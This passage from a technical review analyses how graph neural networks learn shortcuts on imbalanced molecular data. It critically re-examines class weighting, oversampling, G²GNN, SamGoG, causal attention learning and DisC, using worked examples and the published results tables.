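| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2 | 70.5 ± 17.8 | 31.5 ± 6.9 | 30.7 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9 ± 4.2 | 74.3 ± 18.7 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 25.3 ± 9.4 |

On the random graphs, average accuracy rose from 51–60% to 71–74%, but the runs varied widely, which could mean that some learned the motifs almost perfectly while others did no better than chance. For GCN, the 11-point gain is about as large as its standard error. The colour cue was also artificially strong. In Fazla and Hashemi's linear model, its value of 100 makes it 10,000 times as strong as an ordinary colour, so the results may not carry over to a subtle molecular shortcut.

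The gains on the digits were smaller, and GraphSAGE did slightly worse. GIN's ordinary score of 0.20 probably means 20%, because an accuracy of 0.2% would be far below random guessing. Its gain would then be about 13 points.

Annotating every graph is expensive, so Younesian and colleagues also tested ways to select fewer than 20% of the training graphs. They recommend choosing graphs whose gradients are concentrated on a few nodes, because such a confident explanation may indicate a simple shortcut. For GIN, random selection was best on both datasets. Averaged over the four networks, the recommended strategy reached 59.3% on the random graphs, compared with 59.9% for random selection, and 28.3% on the digits, compared with 28.0%, which gives little reason to prefer it.

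### Using an early network as a guide

Yue and colleagues' method, shortcut-guided rationalisation, needs no annotations. It assumes that a network learns shortcuts first. A preliminary network, the guider, therefore trains for only two to four passes through the data and then stays fixed. A second network gives each node a probability of belonging to the deciding substructure and computes one vector for that part, $h_r$, and one for the rest, $h_e$. If $h_s$ is the guider's vector, training minimises

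$$I(h_r; h_s) - I(h_e; h_s),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one vector reveals about another. This pushes whatever the guider has learned out of $h_r$ and into $h_e$. Further terms keep predictions stable when $h_r$ is combined with the remainder of a different graph.

To support the assumption, Yue and colleagues added 1,000 graphs with a cycle on a tree base to 3,000 evenly mixed motif graphs. After two training passes, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but still high on the others. The base alone does not justify such confidence, because only about 1,333 of the 2,000 trees contained a cycle. A network that used only the base would do best to predict "cycle" for a tree with a probability of 67%, which gives a loss of 0.41 on the added graphs. The early network had probably learned something about the cycle itself. If so, removing the guider's information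 from $h_r$ could also remove part of the deciding substructure.

The method still improved results on real molecules. On ogbg-molhiv, Yue and colleagues report gains of 4.98% over GIN and 6.94% over GCN. Adding the guider to the GCN version of Sui and colleagues' causal attention method improved its average over five molecular datasets by 2.82%. These datasets have no shortcut labels, so the gains do not show that the guider found any shortcuts. On MolBACE, one of these datasets, performance was best when the guider was trained for three passes and declined with longer training.

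The best time to stop training the guider probably varies. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, the network should learn M first if ring R is less than 1.67 times as strong as M, and the guider would then steer training away from M, the correct motif. With 900 inactive and 100 active molecules, a guider stopped very early may have learned little except to predict "inactive".

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do harm when there is no serious shortcut. They suggest first checking whether an ordinary explanation-producing network does much worse on data from a different distribution. But unfamiliar molecules can also cause such a drop, as the scaffold splits showed, so the check could lead someone to use the method where no shortcut exists.

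## Does reweighting or oversampling the scarce class help?

When active molecules are scarce, they contribute few terms to the training loss. Class weighting makes those terms larger by multiplying each graph's loss by a factor that depends only on its class, usually the inverse of the class size. Oversampling repeats the scarce graphs instead. Both methods counteract the bias towards the majority class, but their effect on shortcuts is limited because neither uses information about substructures.

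### What class weights leave unchanged

With a weight $w_c$ for each class $c$, the training loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid G_i).$$

Suppose class $c$ has $n_c$ graphs, of which $n_{c,S}$ contain a substructure $S$. The class has a total weight of $w_c n_c$, and the graphs with $S$ account for $w_c n_{c,S}$ of it. Their share is

$$\frac{w_c\, n_{c,S}}{w_c\, n_c} = \frac{n_{c,S}}{n_c},$$

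the same as without weights. Repeating every graph in the class $w_c$ times gives the same result. In the running example, ring R occurs in 80% of the active and 20% of the inactive molecules, and no choice of class weights changes either figure.

Class weights do change the proportion of active molecules among those with the ring. The odds that such a molecule is active are

$$\frac{w_{\text{act}}\,n_{\text{act}}}{w_{\text{inact}}\,n_{\text{inact}}} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{active})}{P(R \mid \text{inactive})}.$$

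The second factor is always 0.80/0.20 = 4. Without weights, the first factor is 1/9, so the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Weighting the active molecules ninefold raises the first factor to 1 and the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The table also shows group weighting, which gives each of the four groups the same total weight.

| | No weights | Class weights | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
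| Active, with and without R | 80 and 20 | 720 and 180 | 250 and 250 |
| Inactive, with and without R | 180 and 720 | 180 and 720 | 250 and 250 |
| Chance of activity with R | 31% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of activity without R | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted accuracy, "always inactive" | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted accuracy, "active if R" | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Weighted accuracy, "active if M" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

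Without class weights, calling every molecule inactive scores 10 points higher than the shortcut of labelling molecules by the ring. With class weights, the shortcut scores 30 points higher. A network that has learned only the ring will therefore stop calling every molecule inactive once the classes are weighted, but it will still fail because it will label molecules by the ring.

Class weights do not, however, increase the pull on the ring's weight relative to the pull on motif M's at the start of training. In the simplified final layer used earlier, with every prediction at 0.5, the general pull towards "inactive" is now zero. The pull on the ring's weight is 720 × 0.5 − 180 × 0.5 = 270, and the pull on M's is 900 × 0.5 = 450. The ratio is 0.6, the same as it was without weights once the network had learned that active molecules are rare. Class weighting skips the stage in which the network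 learns to predict the majority class by default, so the ring and M compete from the start.

This result requires the ring to be equally reliable in both classes. After balancing, the aligned fraction α is the average of the two classes' fractions, so it rises if the ring is more reliable among the scarce molecules. Suppose 95% of the active molecules have the ring and 60% of the inactive ones lack it. Then α is 0.635 without weights and 0.775 with them. This pattern could easily arise if chemists derived the active molecules from one parent compound.

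### Equalising the groups

Group weighting removes the association between the ring and activity. After weighting, half of the molecules with the ring are active, and so are half of those without it. The initial pull on the ring's weight is therefore zero, while the pull on M's weight is 250. Removing the association only requires the ring to be equally common in both classes, but weighting the groups equally also balances the classes.

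Weighting the groups equally makes training sensitive to label errors in the smallest group. The 20 active molecules without the ring now supply a quarter of the loss. Each counts 36 times as much as an inactive molecule without the ring, so one wrong label among the 20 does as much damage as 36 in the largest group. If the correlation is perfect, as with the coloured nodes of Younesian and colleagues, two groups are empty, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples. The number of groups also doubles with each additional substructure suspected of being a shortcut, so three such substructures already make 16 groups.

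Discarding graphs can also equalise the groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes a procedure that randomly removes examples from each larger group until it is the size of the smallest. In the running example, this would keep 80 of the 1,000 molecules. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, it would keep 224 of 4,795.

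Group subsampling can still be safer than group weighting, even though it discards so much data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compares the two on a toy problem in which an ordinary network relies mainly on the spurious feature. Both methods led the network to use the feature that determines the label. With weighting, though, worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, so the experimenter had to stop training at the right time. This is probably because a network can reduce the heavily weighted errors by memorising a few examples. Choosing when to stop requires group labels in the validation set as well as the training set, and the smallest validation group may have only a few members.

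All of this assumes that we know each graph's group. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods on images, once with the true group labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters attribution maps to find the different ways a model reaches its decisions. The clustering worked poorly when features were complex or the imbalance was severe. Molecules would add another difficulty, because attribution maps over different sets of atoms do not line up the way maps over images of the same size do.

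Another approach infers the groups from a network's mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender describe but did not test, trains a preliminary network and gives extra weight to the examples that network misclassifies. If the preliminary network labels molecules active whenever they have the ring, it misclassifies the 20 active molecules without it and the 180 inactive ones with it. Counting those 200 four times makes the chance of activity 10% both with and without the ring, so the association disappears. But if the preliminary network labels every molecule inactive, its mistakes are the 100 active molecules, and giving them extra weight is just class weighting. The method can therefore fail on imbalanced data even though it works on the same shortcut in balanced data.

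Fazla and Hashemi first train a preliminary network, weighting each class inversely to its size in the first pass to prevent the network from predicting only the majority class. After that, the weights depend only on the loss and favor the easiest examples, so that the network learns the shortcut as thoroughly as possible. A second network learns what is left. They use the two networks to score the difficulty of each example's shortcut and deciding feature separately, then use the scores to select a training subset. Training an ordinary network on 10% of Waterbirds, selected this way, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training. Because the class weights apply only to the first pass, a strong imbalance might still lead the preliminary network to predict only the majority class.

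### How G²GNN works

G²GNN, which Wang and colleagues designed for scarce classes, combines oversampling with a graph of graphs, in which each node stands for a whole molecule or protein. It computes the similarity of every pair of graphs with a shortest-path kernel, which compares the distances between nodes in one graph with those in the other. It then links each graph to its two to four most similar graphs.

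The method duplicates scarce graphs until the classes are equal. During training, it makes two altered copies of each graph by deleting some edges or blanking some nodes' features. A GIN with a sum readout turns every copy into a vector, and the method then averages each vector with those of its neighbours in the graph of graphs:

$$P^{(l+1)} = \hat{D}^{-1}\hat{A}\,P^{(l)}.$$

The rows of $P^{(l)}$ are the graph vectors after $l$ rounds of averaging, $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of links between graphs (including a link from each graph to itself), and $\hat{D}$ contains the number of links per graph. After one to three rounds, a small network predicts each graph's class. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty when the predictions for the two copies of a graph differ from a sharpened version of their average.

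The printed sharpening formula raises the probabilities to the power τ, with τ = 0.5. That would flatten them, turning 80% and 20% into 67% and 33%. The intended exponent is presumably 1/τ, which would give 94% and 6%.

Unlike an ordinary graph classifier, G²GNN passes messages between molecules. Wang and colleagues argue that this is safe because, with up to five neighbours per graph, 70% to 80% of the links in the datasets they examined join graphs of the same class. But those neighbours may be linked by features that are irrelevant to their class. Two active molecules built on the same irrelevant scaffold have a similar overall structure, so they will often be neighbours, and averaging their vectors then reinforces the scaffold's signal.

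It is also unclear what duplicating scarce-class graphs contributes to the links between graphs. Wang and colleagues write that duplication supplies enough scarce-class graphs to serve as neighbours, but their algorithm builds the graph of graphs before duplicating. If the copies were linked too, a scarce-class graph's nearest neighbours would include exact copies of itself.

### Results on seven datasets

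Wang and colleagues used their 9 to 1 ratio on seven datasets. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over 50 random splits, for GIN with no correction, with class weights, and with oversampling, and for the version of G²GNN that blanks node features.

| | GIN | Class weights | Oversampling | G²GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 52.5 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| PROTEINS | 25.3 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| D&D | 10.0 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
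| NCI1 | 18.2 | 36.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| PTC-MR | 17.7 | 37.0 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| DHFR | 36.0 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| REDDIT-B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

Oversampling alone raised macro-F1 by an average of 31 points, and the rest of G²GNN added 3 more. The comparison also slightly favours G²GNN, because its graph of graphs includes the test graphs. Their labels stay hidden, but their vectors influence the training graphs' vectors, which does not happen in the plain GIN.

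Many of the uncorrected GIN's scores are far below what guessing would give. Label shift explains most of this and is the likely cause of the model's low accuracy on NCI1, because the class that was scarce in training dominates the test set. The table shows the calculation for NCI1, MUTAG and REDDIT-B, which Qin and colleagues describe as balanced. The calculation assumes that all graphs not used for training or validation go into the test set.

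| | Test graphs of the class scarce in training | Test graphs of the class common in training | Accuracy of always predicting the common class | Accuracy of GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 53 | 35 | 40% | 56.8% |
| NCI1 | about 1,855 | about 255 | 12% | 18.9% |
| REDDIT-B | 900 | 100 | 10% | 36.0% |

On NCI1, a network that always predicted the training set's majority class would score 12%. The 18.9% is therefore slightly better than that baseline, and it is due much more to the reversed test set than to the class imbalance.

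D&D appears to be an extreme case. The common class needs 540 proteins for training and validation, out of 1,178 in the whole dataset. If it has no more than 540, none are left for testing. Every test protein then belongs to the scarce class, the F1 score of the other class is zero, and a network with accuracy $a$ has a macro-F1 of

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The reported scores fit this formula closely. For GIN with oversampling, an accuracy of 70.6% gives a macro-F1 of 41.4, and the paper reports 41.2. For G²GNN, 79.0% gives 44.1, and the paper reports 43.9. All twelve models fall just below the formula, which is expected because the scores are averages over many splits and the formula is concave. The D&D test set therefore almost certainly contained a single class. Always predicting the scarce class would score 100% there, so the scores measure how strongly each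 method favours that class, not whether it can tell enzymes from other proteins.

For NCI1, one can use the test proportions and a network's accuracy and macro-F1 to calculate the share of each class it recognised. The results are approximate because the reported scores are averages. For the uncorrected GIN, the calculation assumes that it recognised every molecule in the common class.

| NCI1 | Accuracy | Scarce class recognised | Common class recognised |
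|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 18.9% | 8% | 100% (assumed) |
| Class weights | 39.2% | 33% | 82% |
| Oversampling | 71.8% | 72% | 67% |
| G²GNN | 74.9% | 73% | 88% |

Oversampling raised the average score across the two classes from 54% to 70%, a gain that can't be explained only by shifting the cutoff to favour the class that makes up most of the test set. G²GNN raised the average further, to 81%, but almost all of that additional gain came from the class that was already common in training.

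This contradicts the interpretation of Wang and colleagues, who concluded that the parts they added to oversampling mainly help the scarce class. They based this on macro-F1 generally improving more than accuracy. But macro-F1 gives more weight than accuracy to whichever class is rarer *in the test set*, and in most of these test sets that is the class that was common in training.

### Why weights and duplicates give different results

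Giving a graph from the scarce class nine times the weight adds as much to the total loss as repeating it nine times. Yet the two methods' macro-F1 scores differed by 22 points on both NCI1 and REDDIT-B. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their implementation, which sets the weights from the graphs in the current batch. Class proportions vary between batches, so the weights do not guarantee balance over the whole training set.

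The noise in each training step may matter more. In a batch of 32 graphs from a training set with a ratio of 9 to 1, about three belong to the scarce class, and about 3% of batches have none. Oversampling raises the number to about 16. The average gradient for the scarce class then comes from five times as many graphs, and its random error is less than half as large. Francazi and colleagues found the same weakness when they rescaled gradients in small batches.

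Oversampling also lengthens training. Oversampling 30 graphs to match 270 gives 540 graphs per pass instead of 300, so a network makes 1.8 times as many updates for the same number of passes. Running times on PROTEINS are consistent with this. GIN took 24.3 seconds without a correction, 25.3 with class weights and 40.7 with oversampling. If the weighted network needed more updates, training it longer would close part of the gap with oversampling.

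The way the final model was chosen could be another cause. G²GNN duplicates graphs from the scarce class in the validation set as well as the training set, so that the validation score does not favour the common class. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they did the same for the class-weighted GIN. If its validation set kept the ratio of 9 to 1, a model that always predicted the common class would have 90% validation accuracy, and selecting the model with the highest validation accuracy would favour the behaviour that the weights were meant to prevent.

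Two other baselines, InfoGraph and GraphCL, first learn graph vectors without labels, then train a classifier on all the vectors at once instead of in batches. With both, reweighting and oversampling gave almost the same macro-F1 on NCI1 (53.1 and 53.4 for InfoGraph, 50.1 and 49.9 for GraphCL). This supports the explanation based on batches, but the validation set could still explain the difference, because a small classifier on fixed vectors may depend less on when training stops. A decisive test would use fixed weights for the whole dataset, the same number of updates and the same validation set for both methods.

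### Synthetic minority graphs

Exact copies carry a risk of their own. Gao and colleagues warn that random oversampling can lead a classifier to overfit, because repeated examples encourage overly specific rules. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new examples between existing ones instead. For graphs, Wang and colleagues applied it to the vectors after the readout, since blending two molecules directly may not produce a valid molecule. A new vector is

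$$z_{\text{new}} = z_i + u\,(z_j - z_i),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are neighbouring vectors from the scarce class and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

SMOTE does not weaken a shortcut either. If one coordinate records the ring, it averages 0.8 over both the active molecules and random blends of them. Because SMOTE pairs nearest neighbours, molecules with the ring will mostly blend with others that have it, and few of the new vectors will resemble an active molecule without the ring. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SMOTE did about as well as class weights on most datasets and worse than simple copies on six of the seven. Its macro-F1 on NCI1 was 40.4. It also worked within each batch, so it may have suffered from the same shortage of scarce graphs.

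Ma, Pang and Chen (2024), in *Imbalanced Graph Classification with Multi-scale Oversampling Graph Neural Networks*, extended oversampling to pairs of graphs and to parts of graphs. Their method, MOSGNN, has three branches that train together. One classifies whole graphs after duplicating those from the scarce class. Another predicts whether at least one of two graphs is from the scarce class. With 100 active molecules (the scarce class) and 900 inactive ones, 94,950 different pairs include an active molecule, so this branch has far more varied training examples than the 100 active graphs alone provide.

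The remaining branch randomly deletes nodes and edges to make ten subgraphs of each graph, scores each subgraph, and averages the three highest scores from a pair of graphs. The idea is that only some parts of a graph are relevant to its class. However, the branch cannot distinguish relevant parts from merely correlated ones, because a subgraph with either ring R or motif M can get a high score.

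Ma and colleagues tested MOSGNN on 16 molecular datasets with between 3.6 and 25.9 majority graphs for each minority graph. They measured F1 on the minority class and chose the best cutoff for every method, so differences in where a method places the cutoff should matter little. MOSGNN was best on all 16, and plain oversampling had the second-best average rank:

| Method | Average rank of six |
|---|---|
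| MOSGNN | 1.0 |
| Oversampling | 2.4 |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard graphs) | 3.1 |
| Logit adjustment (shifts scores by class frequency) | 4.3 |
| Mixup (blends graphs, including across classes) | 4.8 |
| SMOTE | 5.4 |

MOSGNN beat oversampling by an average of about 0.04 in F1. On six datasets, the full method scored exactly the same as the version without the subgraph branch, apparently because tuning had switched that branch off. On the nine NCI datasets, which record anticancer tests, the underlying network mattered more than the extra branches. A GIN with plain oversampling averaged 0.51 on them, compared with 0.46 for MOSGNN with its usual GCN, and was ahead on all nine. The comparison ranks the remedies but doesn't show how much any of them helped, because it doesn't include a network without correction for imbalance.

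### Benchmarks and newer methods

In IGL-Bench, Qin and colleagues independently tested G²GNN. They used only 10% of the graphs for training, with a milder class ratio of 7 to 3 on the two-class datasets that later work reused. G²GNN raised GIN's accuracy from 61.1% to 69.6% on REDDIT-B and from 55.4% to 63.6% on PROTEINS, but lowered it from 63.4% to 61.1% on Frankenstein and from 65.0% to 62.1% on COLLAB, the only dataset with three classes. DataDec, which repeatedly selects an informative subset of the graphs for training, was the most consistent method. It reached 78.4% on REDDIT-B and 71.5% on COLLAB.

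The main comparison leaves out GIN trained with class weights and GIN trained with duplicated graphs from the scarce class. Oversampling accounted for most of G²GNN's gain in the original experiments, so DataDec's selection procedure may contribute less to its lead than the benchmark suggests.

The same gap affects SamGoG, the 2025 method of Wang, Ding and Xie, which they compared with the benchmark's methods. It also builds a graph of graphs, but replaces the kernel with a learned similarity. A preliminary classifier predicts class probabilities for each graph, and the similarity of graphs $i$ and $j$ is the probability that they belong to the same class:

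$$S_{ij} = \sum_{c} P_i(c)\,P_j(c).$$

For a training graph, $P_i$ is its true label. SamGoG draws new links between graphs at random in every pass, with similar graphs more likely to be linked. A second network then classifies each graph from its own vector and those of its neighbours. On the datasets with about 1,000 to 2,000 graphs, computing the similarities takes milliseconds, while kernels take seconds to minutes.

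The design may also create a shortcut. A training graph's true label helps determine its neighbours, so the second network can predict the label from them without using the graph itself. A test graph's neighbours depend instead on the preliminary prediction. If that prediction relies on ring R, a molecule with the ring will be linked mainly to active molecules, and the second network may repeat the mistake with more confidence.

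The table shows accuracy with GIN as the underlying network, for equal classes and for a ratio of 9 to 1.

| | PTC-MR | D&D | IMDB-B | REDDIT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, equal | 50.4% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| GIN, 9 to 1 | 39.4% | 41.5% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| DataDec, equal | 54.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% | 79.3% |
| DataDec, 9 to 1 | 58.7% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| SamGoG, equal | 59.7% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 77.7% |
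| SamGoG, 9 to 1 | 58.8% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 78.4% |

The imbalance lowered GIN's score by 11 to 23 points and SamGoG's by at most 3. But SamGoG beat GIN by about 9 points on PTC-MR and D&D even when the classes were equal in size, so part of its advantage is unrelated to scarcity. At a class ratio of 9 to 1, SamGoG was less than a point ahead of DataDec on every dataset except D&D.

Label shift also affects these results, but less than in the earlier experiments. With 200 training and 200 validation graphs from REDDIT-B, both at a ratio of 9 to 1, the test set would contain 960 graphs of the scarce class and 640 of the common one. SamGoG's rules for distributing links assume that labelled and unlabelled graphs have the same class proportions. They give more links to training graphs of the common class, the opposite of what class weighting does, because those graphs' neighbours more often share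 their label.

### When balancing the classes makes the worst group worse

Balancing the classes does not always help, even by the usual metrics. Class weights lowered a GCN's macro-F1 by 21 points on Zhao and colleagues' synthetic graphs. Researchers outside graph learning have found a different kind of harm, which class-level metrics can miss.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) compares class-balanced subsampling, oversampling and weighting with training on the original class proportions, using pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CivilComments (online comments). On CelebA and CivilComments, which have more unequal classes than Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both oversampling and weighting. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the minority group within the minority class, because oversampling repeats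 its few examples very often and weighting gives them very large weights.

The corresponding group in the running example is the 20 active molecules without ring R. A network that has already learned the ring can fit these molecules by memorising them, even though they are counterexamples to the shortcut and class weighting multiplies their influence by nine. If it does, it has no remaining errors to make it learn motif M, and it will misclassify new active molecules without the ring.

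Graph experiments create the conditions for such a collapse. Ma and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data, and on their most imbalanced dataset, oversampling shows the model each scarce molecule about 26 times per pass, or more than 5,000 times in all. They report F1 for the minority class but not worst-group accuracy, so it is unknown whether that accuracy collapsed. The papers on G²GNN, IGL-Bench and SamGoG report results over all graphs, by class or by graph size. None of the four papers defines groups by a shortcut, so none repeats on graphs the experiments done with images and text.

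The F1 scores reported for these methods do not show whether a network relies on a shortcut. If a network has learned only to detect ring R, class weights raise its macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.66 by making it predict "active" whenever R is present instead of always predicting "inactive", but its worst-group accuracy stays at zero. A shortcut can also produce a good F1 on the scarce class. With 20 inactive molecules for every active one, and a ring found in 90% of the active and 10% of the inactive molecules, predicting "active" whenever the ring is present gives an F1 of 0.46, the same as MOSGNN's average on the nine NCI datasets. This match is not evidence that MOSGNN used such a ring. Checking would require testing it on active molecules that lack the suspected substructure and inactive molecules that contain it.

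## Can a model be trained to separate the deciding substructure from the rest?

Class weighting scales the loss for a whole molecule, so it cannot favour motif M over ring R when a molecule contains both. Other methods split each graph during training into a part that should contain the deciding substructure and a remainder, and predict the label from the first part. The training data do not mark these parts, so the network has to learn the split from the graphs and their labels.

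### The causal diagram and the backdoor adjustment

A causal diagram joins variables by arrows from causes to effects. In the diagram that Sui and colleagues use, a graph $G$ contains a deciding feature $C$ and a shortcut $S$. Both influence the network's vector for the graph, $H$, which produces the prediction $Y$:

$$C \leftarrow G \rightarrow S, \qquad C \rightarrow H \leftarrow S, \qquad H \rightarrow Y.$$

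The deciding feature influences the prediction through $H$, but a second path also links them, $C \leftarrow G \rightarrow S \rightarrow H \rightarrow Y$. Because of this "backdoor path", $C$ and $Y$ can be correlated even if the network ignores $C$. The backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, removes the path's contribution:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s).$$

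Here $do(C)$ means that someone sets $C$ instead of observing it. An ordinary conditional probability would weight each value $s$ of the shortcut by $P(s \mid C)$, its frequency among graphs with that deciding feature.

In the running example, ring R occurs in 80% of the molecules with motif M, 20% of those without it, and 26% overall. The rule "active if R" therefore labels 80% of the molecules with M active and 20% of the others, which makes M appear to affect its predictions. After the adjustment, both figures are 26%, so M has no effect on this rule's predictions. For the rule "active if M", the figures are 100% and 0% both before and after the adjustment.

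Using the formula requires knowing which part of the graph is $C$ and which is $S$, and the formula does not help find them. Like group weighting, it also requires examples of every combination of deciding feature and shortcut.

### How causal attention learning works

Sui and colleagues' causal attention learning (CAL) is designed to learn the split and apply the adjustment together. A message-passing network first computes a vector for each atom. Two small networks then give each atom and each bond a score between 0 and 1. These scores form a mask. Multiplying the atom features and connections by the mask gives the first part of the molecule, and multiplying them by one minus the mask gives the second, so an atom with weight 0.9 in the first part has weight 0.1 in the second. Each part goes through its own message-passing layer and readout, which produce the vectors $h_i^c$ and $h_i^t$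 for molecule $i$.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{unif}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{caus}}.$$

The first, $L_{\text{sup}}$, is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the label from $h_i^c$. The second, $L_{\text{unif}}$, penalises predictions from $h_i^t$ that differ from equal probabilities for all classes. For the third, CAL adds $h_i^c$ to the second part of a randomly chosen molecule $j$ from the same batch and requires the label of molecule $i$:

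$$L_{\text{caus}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_i \mid h_i^c + h_j^t\big).$$

This random pairing imitates the sum over $s$ in the backdoor adjustment. Like SMOTE for graphs, it combines vectors instead of the molecules. After training, the model uses only the first part for prediction.

If M is in the first part and the ring R is in the second, random pairing makes R equally common with active and inactive labels, so R no longer helps predict the label. But the losses don't guarantee this split. A separate classifier makes predictions from the second part, and it can satisfy $L_{\text{unif}}$ by giving every class the same probability on every input, even if that part contains useful information. The first part can also contain the whole molecule, in which case R stays correlated with the label after pairing and the network can continue to use both M and R.

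Sui and colleagues argue that training will avoid the whole-graph solution because the deciding part has more mutual information with the label than the full graph does. This is impossible as stated, because a part computed from a graph cannot contain more information about the label than the graph itself. The deciding part may be easier to learn from, but that is a weaker claim.

The ordinary loss $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the main thing that favours M. With equal classes, the best prediction from the ring alone has an average loss of 0.50, whereas prediction from M can reach zero. CAL therefore relies on both the causal diagram and the deciding substructure being the better predictor.

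### What CAL gained

CAL improved all three networks on the motif graphs with tree and Barabási–Albert bases. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets, where $b$ is the share of house graphs with a tree base.

| | $b$ = 0.1 | $b$ = 0.5 (no correlation) | $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9% | 90.9% | 86.0% |
| GCN with CAL | 89.4% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 87.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| GIN with CAL | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.3% |

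The evidence is clearer with GIN, where CAL added only 0.2 points without a shortcut but almost 6 points at either extreme. The GCN gained 4 points even without a shortcut, so much of its improvement must come from something else, such as the additional layers. In an ablation, adding each graph's own second part instead of a random one sharply reduced the GCN's accuracy, though it stayed above that of the plain GCN, so random pairing does contribute on these graphs.

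CAL also raised average accuracy in every comparison on six common molecular, protein and social datasets, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points, usually less than the standard deviation across test folds. Sui and colleagues chose the best of up to 100 combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which favours CAL. They take the gains as a sign that distribution shift is widespread in real datasets, but they split each dataset at random. A shortcut in the training data would therefore usually work on the test data too, and removing it would probably not raise accuracy.

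Later comparisons gave conflicting results. Job, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal integration in graph neural networks toward enhanced classification*, found that CAL consistently outperformed ordinary networks on larger graph classification datasets. But in tests by Yao and colleagues, CAL did worse than ordinary training on motif graphs with a new type of base and on molecules from the HIV data with new scaffolds.

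### Causal attention with unequal classes

Plain CAL rarely beat an ordinary GCN on three datasets with imbalanced labels: PTC (molecules labelled by whether they cause cancer in rodents), Tox21 and ogbg-molhiv. Removing the causal losses changed little. Adding edge features, which describe the bonds, raised accuracy on PTC-FM, the female-mouse subset, from 0.429 to 0.671. The bond information seems to have mattered more than the causal losses, but the right control would be an ordinary GCN with the same edge features.

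Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose, and the comparison lacks a baseline that always predicts the majority class. With two classes, that baseline is at least 50% accurate, so a network that scores 0.429 does worse than a rule that ignores the molecule. A score of 0.671 beats that rule only if the larger class makes up less than 67.1% of the test set. Always predicting "inactive" would score about 96.5% on all of ogbg-molhiv and about 97% on the PPAR-gamma assay in Tox21. Readers need the class ratios in both the training and test sets to interpret accuracy on such data, and recall for each class would show whether the scarce class benefited.

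Equal probabilities are also the wrong target for an uninformative part when the classes are unequal. With 100 active and 900 inactive molecules, a part with no information should give a 10% probability of activity. CAL's second loss would penalise this prediction by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51.$$

Using the class proportions as the target would correct the mismatch. The practical benefit might be small because the second classifier has no other task and can learn either constant.

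More importantly, CAL does not reduce the model's bias towards the majority class. If the split is correct, random pairing addresses the shortcut by giving both classes the ring in about 26% of cases, but 90% of the labels are still "inactive". The losses weight every molecule equally, so early training still favours predicting the majority class. Class weights would address that problem.

### DisC trains one network to learn the shortcut

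Fan and colleagues base their method, DisC, on a different diagram, in which hidden deciding and bias features together generate the graph and are correlated in the training data. Separating the features would leave them correlated, so DisC first learns to separate them and then breaks the correlation.

A small network scores each edge from the features of the two nodes it joins. The scores define one subgraph for a "causal" network and the complementary subgraph for a "bias" network. While CAL asks its second part to predict nothing, DisC trains the bias network to predict the label, using the generalised cross-entropy

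$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Its gradient is $p^q$ times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.7$, a graph at $p = 0.9$ gets a factor of 0.93 and one at $p = 0.1$ a factor of 0.20. The bias network thus concentrates on graphs that it already classifies well, which should be those where the shortcut works.

The causal network gives more weight to the graphs that the bias network gets wrong. If $\ell_b$ and $\ell_c$ are the two networks' cross-entropies on a graph, its weight is

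$$W = \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b+\ell_c}.$$

For a digit on a misleading background, the bias network might give the correct label a probability of 5% and the causal network 50%, so $W$ is 0.81. If the bias network gives it 95% instead, $W$ is 0.07. After an initial period, DisC also swaps bias vectors between graphs. The causal network must still predict the label of the graph its causal vector came from, while the bias network predicts the label of the graph the swapped bias vector came from.

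The table shows results for a GCN on the digits with coloured backgrounds. LDD uses a similar two-network scheme from image classification, but without the edge mask. DiffPool is a graph network that merges nodes in stages and has no correction for shortcuts.

| | Bias degree 0.8 | Bias degree 0.9 | Bias degree 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.4% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| GCN with LDD | 65.0% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
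| GCN with DisC | 82.6% | 78.1% | 63.5% |
| DiffPool | 73.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

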